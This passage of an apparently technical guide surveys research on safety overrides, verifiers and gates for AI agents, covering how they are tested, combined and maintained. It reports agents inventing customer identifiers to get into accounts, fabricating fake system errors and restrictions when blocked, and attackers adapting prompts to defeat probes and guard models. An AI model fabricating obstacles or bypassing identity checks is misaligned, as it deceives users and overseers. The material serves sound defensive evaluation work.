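How an override changes an action also affects learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three methods. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, only those from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, and the policy proposes 0.8.

| Method | How it works | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Swaps an unsafe command for a random safe one or a fallback controller's command | Any safe value, such as −0.2 |
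| Projection | Sends the nearest safe command | 0.5 |
| Masking | Rescales the policy's whole range to fit inside the safe range | 0.4 |

Projection sends every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the policy tries those edge commands unusually often. Random replacement spreads its corrections evenly across that range, which encourages exploration. Masking changes safe proposals as well as unsafe ones. For example, it can turn a proposed 0.4 into 0.2.

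Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms (counting two versions of one) with ten random seeds each. All three methods kept the system safe throughout training, while unfiltered policies still violated safety limits after their learning had levelled off. On the drone task, random replacement had the highest average reward of the three and intervened least.

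Of the ways compared for recording a correction, recording the policy's proposed action with an added penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection. It also beat the average unfiltered policy. Recording the executed action improved performance with projection but reduced it with replacement.

Penalties may not always help. In Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid world, the only robot to find the best path received no penalties. Both experiments used simple tasks, so a builder should try training with and without a penalty.

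A fixed filter also limits the policy's best achievable return to that of the best behaviour the filter allows. A filter that blocks only unsafe actions does not reduce a safe policy's return, as Hsu and colleagues argued for their perfect filter, but a filter that also blocks safe actions can. The masking method in this benchmark, for example, needs a safe range with the same centre as the full range. If commands from −0.2 to 0.9 were safe, it could allow only −0.2 to 0.2, and training could not recover the rest.

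### The verifier tax

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while an agent runs, so blocking an action doesn't change the model's policy. But the refusal is added to the model's input and affects the next action it proposes.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured the effect on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. They tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, over 2,970 episodes. In the unfiltered design, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the strictest design, the same model also acted as planner and verifier, and the verifier's prompt included the company's rules. If the verifier rejected a call, the agent could revise it. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal ran anyway.

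The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. It is tempting to blame the verifier for the second figure, but the unfiltered agents did no better:

| Model and domain | Tasks completed, no verifier | Safe success rate, no verifier | Tasks completed, with verifier | Safe success rate, with verifier |
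|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The main cause was invented identifiers. In one unfiltered episode, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details and gave the agent access to an account. GPT-OSS-20B used made-up identifiers in 93.7% of its shop episodes. The verifier was unlikely to stop this because its prompt told it to approve all identity lookups.

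The 94% figure for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop probably leaves out most of these lookups. At that rate, the verifier would have blocked about 16 forbidden proposals for every one it missed, but all the episodes with a verifier together contained only 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that no earlier tool call retrieved. If customers supply their own order numbers, the code would also have to accept identifiers from their messages.

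Dantas and colleagues interpret the study as evidence that blocked agents look for plans that bypass the check instead of failing gracefully. The numbers support this only weakly. In the shop, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% of tasks unsafely without the verifier and 20.9% with it, so most of the invented identifiers were not a reaction to being blocked.

The clearest drawback of the designs with a verifier was that they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, some of them for planning. Rejections had a smaller effect on the task. Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% of episodes with neither, although both figures include unsafe successes. Sah and colleagues report almost no recovery from safety rejections in the shop, but for GPT-OSS-20B this result is based on three cases. In the airline domain, that model recovered in 8 of 25 cases (32%).

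### Deterministic gates that raised task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) found that blocking actions can help agents finish their work. The study used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures left the wrong data in the database without any error message.

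Four gates, short programs that read the database, check a proposed change before it happens. One gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare type, booking time, insurance and flight status make the booking eligible. The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts. In a repeat with 750 new attempts, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

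The gates' results differ from the verifier tax partly because the studies define success differently. Reddy and colleagues counted a task as successful if the final database was correct, even if violations occurred along the way. On that measure, Sah and colleagues' verifier changed success by between −3.4 and +0.6 points, still far below the gates' 12.4 points.

The design of the check probably explains much of the remaining gap. A gate uses the booking record to calculate whether the booking is eligible. Sah and colleagues asked the model that had proposed the cancellation to review it, and a model that misreads a fare rule once may well misread it again. The gates also covered violations that directly corrupt the database, so a correct block preserved the right result. If the customer isn't entitled to a cancellation, stopping it may be most of the task.

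Gates added little in τ²-bench's shop domain, where the tools already reject forbidden changes. The two studies also used different models and task versions, and Reddy and colleagues did not measure safe success as Sah and colleagues define it. An agent with their gates could still get into an account using an invented name.

Even simple gates need individual testing. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired and produced almost the entire gain. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. The system also let a call through if a gate crashed, which avoids false blocks but is a poor default for irreversible actions.

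*Look Before You Leap* (2026) sets such checks using two measures: the share of actions that the check admits and that turn out correct, and the share of admitted actions that silently do the wrong thing. The builder fixes a limit on silent errors and admits as many correct actions as possible within it, because an agent can recover from a mistaken refusal but not from an error nobody notices. This assumes the agent has some acceptable next step after a refusal.

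### Agents that invent obstacles

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied what happens when the agent has no such step. They began the study after a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. When a user threatened that the connection would "die", the agent replied three times with a fake Python error message. Once the user offered a one-time password, the agent carried on normally.

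In the experiments, a controller blocked the user's main request, such as viewing a bill, while a second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then added instructions in stages, each of which could remove another way for the agent to answer truthfully. For example, the agent had to stay in character and could not cite the bank's policies or retract earlier claims.

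The study found no fabricated system failures in 420 turns at the first five levels of pressure, although at the fifth level the agent cited "audit restrictions" that did not appear in its prompt. The agent's other responses were not all desirable. In the first 360 turns, it leaked data from its prompt 62 times and broke character 26 times.

The agent began fabricating once the instructions had removed the data and forbidden it to break character. In one case, it blamed a delayed hand-off between the customer-record system and a billing module, though its prompt described only a customer-records screen, with no billing module or hand-off. Six of eight longer sessions, each 60 turns, contained fabrications. The four sessions at the lower of two pressure levels contained 14 fabricated turns in total, and the four at the higher level contained 71. Giving the agent the correct data restored truthful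 answers only if the data arrived before the fabrications were established, though each condition in that test had a single trial.

Rodríguez and colleagues call the behaviour spontaneous, but their instructions permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at such strategies, and the higher level supplied examples. The study also covers only one older model. It is still a useful warning for builders, because ordinary business rules can create the same conflict. For example, an agent may have to help every customer, stay in character and never discuss its restrictions, while a filter blocks the only tool that would help.

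### What to return after a block

A refusal message must first make clear that the action did not happen. Reddy and colleagues return a structured reason in place of the tool's normal result, so the agent can revise its plan. The message should also name the missing condition and the step that would satisfy it. In one of Sah and colleagues' episodes, the verifier rejected a flight change and told the agent to confirm the customer's identity first, by passport, or by email and postcode. The agent asked for those details and completed the task safely.

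For the shop's $450 refund, the message might read: "Refund not issued. Refunds above $200 need a verified identity. Send the customer a verification code, then propose the refund again." If the customer has already failed the identity check, that advice would be useless, so the message should instead tell the agent that it can't issue this refund and that it should explain this to the customer and offer a transfer to a staff member.

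The agent's other instructions have to let it tell users when it can't do something. If a system prompt forbids any mention of restrictions, the builder should change it at least enough to allow "I can't do that here, but I can transfer you". The harness can also check any system failure the agent reports against the harness's own log and flag errors that never occurred.

The evidence favours allowing only a few retries. In Sah and colleagues' study, more than 95% of the runs of rejections ended after one rejection. Only 28 reached the limit of three, and one of those episodes ended in success. The verifier returned the same reason each time in these episodes, so a limit of five or ten would probably have led to more attempts with little benefit. Both models were fairly small, and a stronger one might make better use of a third attempt.

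A sensible starting point is to allow the agent one revised attempt per rule, then hand over to a person. Retries should be counted per rule because a second refusal can be a sign of progress, as when the refund agent passes the identity check and the approval rule then blocks it. Two refusals under the same rule, with nothing changed in between, suggest that the agent is stuck. When the retries run out, the harness should leave the action blocked.

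## Testing, combining and maintaining overrides

A builder can test an override in six steps, with the cheapest first:

1. Check the rule. Show example cases and the override's verdicts to someone who knows what the policy is for, including cases where only one condition fails.
2. Check coverage. Try a forbidden action by every path the policy could use, and record the result with a sensor that works independently of the override.
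3. Measure misses and false blocks on fresh data, meaning cases that nobody used to write the rules or set the thresholds.
4. Ask people who know how the override works to get past it.
5. Run whole tasks with and without the override, and compare the safe success rates.
6. Measure the delay under the heaviest traffic the system has to handle.

For a shield or safety filter, the first step also covers the model of the environment. The builder can replay recorded runs and look for state changes that the model rules out.

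### Fresh data and informed attackers

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, shows why the data must be fresh. Yang tested several checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check, a set of 174 text-matching rules, missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two collections that the developers had used to tune or patch the rules. It missed 53% in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules did not target.

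Thresholds can transfer just as badly from one set of prompts to another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a probe's threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark.

The test cases must not reveal the answer. In Yang's third collection, a DeepSeek model acting as judge missed 5 of 87 harmful actions. When it could also read people's descriptions of the actions, which often named the threat, it missed none.

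The builder also has to decide how to count cases that the override sends to a person. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is only fair if somebody reviews the cases, so a report should give both.

A good score on fresh data still doesn't predict how an override will perform against someone trying to defeat it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts that an automated attacker had adapted to it. They also tested a guard model, a separate classifier that reads prompts and answers. It let through 3% of attacks by one automated attacker and 19% by another, even though the second made about a thirtieth as many attempts. The protected model was an older one with 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates matter less than the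 difference between attackers. Because of that difference, a builder should test an override against more than one kind of attacker.

Whole-task tests can reveal problems that a count of blocked actions misses, such as the verifier tax. Few developers measure delay properly. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found a delay in milliseconds reported for only one. None of the studies they reviewed measured the effect on total task time.

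An average delay can hide slow checks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system with a target of 100 milliseconds per check. At least 90% of checks met the target at every traffic level tested, but at 30 requests a second the slowest 1% did not. An agent that makes 200 calls per session would hit about two of those slow checks each session.

### Why most blocks can be mistaken

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. An override blocks 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are justified.

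The share of blocks that are justified is called precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-block rate.

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does, so precision will be lower in deployment than in testing. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge detected 95.4% of rogue agent runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts would be correct if 8.1% of runs were rogue, as in the test set. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue, about one alert in 590 would be correct.

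When harm is rare, reducing false blocks improves precision much more than catching the last few harmful actions does. In the company example, perfect detection would raise the number of justified blocks only from 99 to 100. Cutting the false-block rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of all blocks justified.

Low precision wastes the most time when a person has to review the blocked actions. Reviewing all of them at 30 seconds each takes 84 hours and finds 99 harmful actions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends choosing a threshold based on how many alerts the team can handle.

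### What a clean test proves

If an override stops every harmful action in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An override with failure rate p would pass all 300 trials with probability (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. When there are no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

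The trials have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one attack may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

The attacks must also be able to succeed against a weak defence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the value of a clean result depends on how much more often the test would find a failure in an unsafe system than in a safe one. Anthropic's clean result for auto mode illustrates the problem. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time. If 720 independent attempts were made at that rate, there would be about a 50% chance that all 720 would fail, even with no override.

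Skilled testers can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a testing team would defeat a weak override 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails to defeat the override, the odds that it is strong rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that if a weak override failed on one fixed prompt in 1,000 and a strong one on one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

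None of these bounds covers an adversary who adapts. The 1% bound applies to new cases drawn in the same way as the 300 trials, but an attacker chooses the cases. If one unusual wording gets past the override, a random test will probably miss it, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

### Layers that fail together

Builders often combine overrides, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two overrides each miss 5% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of harmful actions get past both.

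Misses are often not independent, because some cases are hard for every layer. Suppose 10% of harmful actions are well disguised, and each of two layers misses half of those and none of the rest. Each layer then misses 5% of all harmful actions, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 0.25%. But even if the layers err independently on the disguised actions, both miss a quarter of them, which is 2.5% of all harmful actions, or ten times as many.

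Yang measured how often real checks miss the same actions. These results count an action sent to a person as caught:

| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules and a language-model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula that connects the separate and joint miss rates:

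joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' individual miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For the two judges in the table, ρ is about 0.43. If two layers with that correlation each missed 5% of cases, both would miss the same case about 2.3% of the time, roughly nine times as often as independent layers would.

Using a judge from another company didn't help much. The DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with those of the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with one another's. Adding a different kind of check helped more. Yang took every possible set of three judges and added either a fourth judge or the text-matching rules, this time counting cases sent to a person as missed. Across the four sets, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22.

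Improving one layer may not improve the combination. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. A builder choosing a new layer should therefore test it on the cases that the existing layers miss.

Yang found no detectable correlation between the rules and the judges, but the data were too limited to establish independence. On commands collected by another team, every check missed most cases, and their misses overlapped. Nobody in the study adapted attacks to the checks, and an attacker could look for actions that defeat both the rules and the judges.

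Measuring how well safeguards work together requires attacking the complete system. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with six safeguards around one model. They first attacked each safeguard separately and estimated from the results that 47% of harmful requests would get through all six. When they attacked the complete system, 57% got through. The strongest safeguard alone let through 65%, so the other five helped, but less than the estimate suggested.

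### False blocks and interference

False blocks also combine. The effect depends on whether any layer can block an action or all of them must agree. For two independent layers that each miss 5% of harmful actions and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, the results are:

| Rule for combining | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer can block | 0.25% | 1.99% |
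| Both layers must agree | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Anthropic's two-stage classifier for auto mode follows the second pattern, which is why its slower stage reduced false blocks but increased misses.

The table assumes that neither layer changes what the other receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards together and found that this assumption can fail. The protected model alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused in at least one test. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that were not refused in any of those tests.

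Two of the seven safeguards changed how the model generated its answer. One added instructions that encouraged refusal, and the other ran several altered copies of the prompt and took a majority vote. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The system's probes then read activations that these changes had already affected.

Steering can interfere with a probe in the same way, since it changes the values the probe reads. A builder who combines them should calibrate the probe with steering on, or have it read from a layer earlier than those where steering is applied.

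### Keeping an override working

An override needs to log every decision, including decisions to allow an action. *Persona Guardrail* records the decision, the agent, the rule checked, the policy version, the delay and the final outcome. Qi and colleagues recommend making such logs tamper-evident and removing personal information from them.

The log should also record which model answered each call. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but the older Opus 4.8 handled 50 of the 112 batches of cases. In 36 of those batches, only the model name in the call record showed the change.

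A rising block rate could mean more attacks or more mistaken blocks, so someone has to review a sample of the override's decisions. Sampling works well for finding mistaken blocks but poorly for finding the rare harmful actions that it allows. In the company example, the override allows 989,902 actions, of which one is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 allowed actions would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Regularly submitting known harmful actions in a test environment is a better way to check whether detection has deteriorated.

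Override rules need version numbers, tests and review, like any other important software. Each failure should become a permanent test case. A new version can first run in shadow mode alongside the current one, and someone has to decide which was right when their outputs differ.

Overrides need retesting after every model update. A steering vector or probe is fitted to the activations of one model. If the new model's activation vectors have the same length, the old probe will still return scores, but they may be meaningless. The builder has to refit the probe and reset its threshold.

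Judges that read text can change just as much. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. An earlier set of results, labeled as Sonnet 4.6 but collected with different instructions and batch sizes, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms, so a change to the prompt or the surrounding program is also a reason to retest.

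The builder should decide in advance who may switch the override off. The agent must not have that permission, or any password that would let it grant itself the permission. A pilot can reasonably overrule Auto GCAS because the system exists to protect the pilot, but a chatbot user shouldn't be able to switch off a classifier that protects other people from what the user might do. When an administrator needs to suspend a rule, the suspension should cover only that rule, expire automatically and leave a record of the reason.

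The last decision is whether to allow actions (fail open) or block them (fail closed) when the check is unavailable. Suppose the checking service is down 0.1% of the time. If it fails open, about 0.1% of harmful actions get through unchecked. That hardly matters for a classifier that already misses 5%, but it makes outages the main source of failures for an exact rule that otherwise never fails. An attacker who can overload the service can also choose when the outages happen. Payments and deletions should therefore usually fail closed, while a harmless lookup can fail open.

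### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a method from medicine for rating how certain a finding is, to grade nine main claims from their review of 38 studies on language-model agents. Seven claims received the lowest rating, Very Low, and two received Moderate. A Very Low rating means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. It doesn't mean the effect is absent.

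Each claim started at High and lost a level for each type of weakness. All seven of the lowest-rated claims lost three levels, for limitations in how researchers ran the studies, narrow or artificial test settings, and imprecision. The level for imprecision was usually lost because only one study supported the claim. The evidence for the verifier tax, for example, comes from one study on one benchmark, with no confidence intervals for its main figures.

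The two Moderate claims are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models usually get the grammar right when they translate requirements into temporal logic. Neither claim shows that overrides work.

The ratings could have been lower still. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High because they considered benchmark tests more controlled. One person selected the studies, and a later check found 11 relevant papers missing from the review, including those on GuardAgent and ShieldAgent. The ratings don't cover shields and safety filters for machines.

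A better study would test one override on several policies and several realistic settings, with fixed model versions and published rules and code. It would repeat each run, report confidence intervals and include enough harmful cases to measure the miss rate. Measuring a miss rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 independent harmful cases. The study would also compare the override with a simpler one, have informed attackers test the complete system, and report safe success and delay on the same tasks. A separate team would then repeat the study.

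Researchers also need to agree on how to report the results. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has proposed a step-by-step plan for evaluating safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that connects test results to the decision whether to deploy a system.
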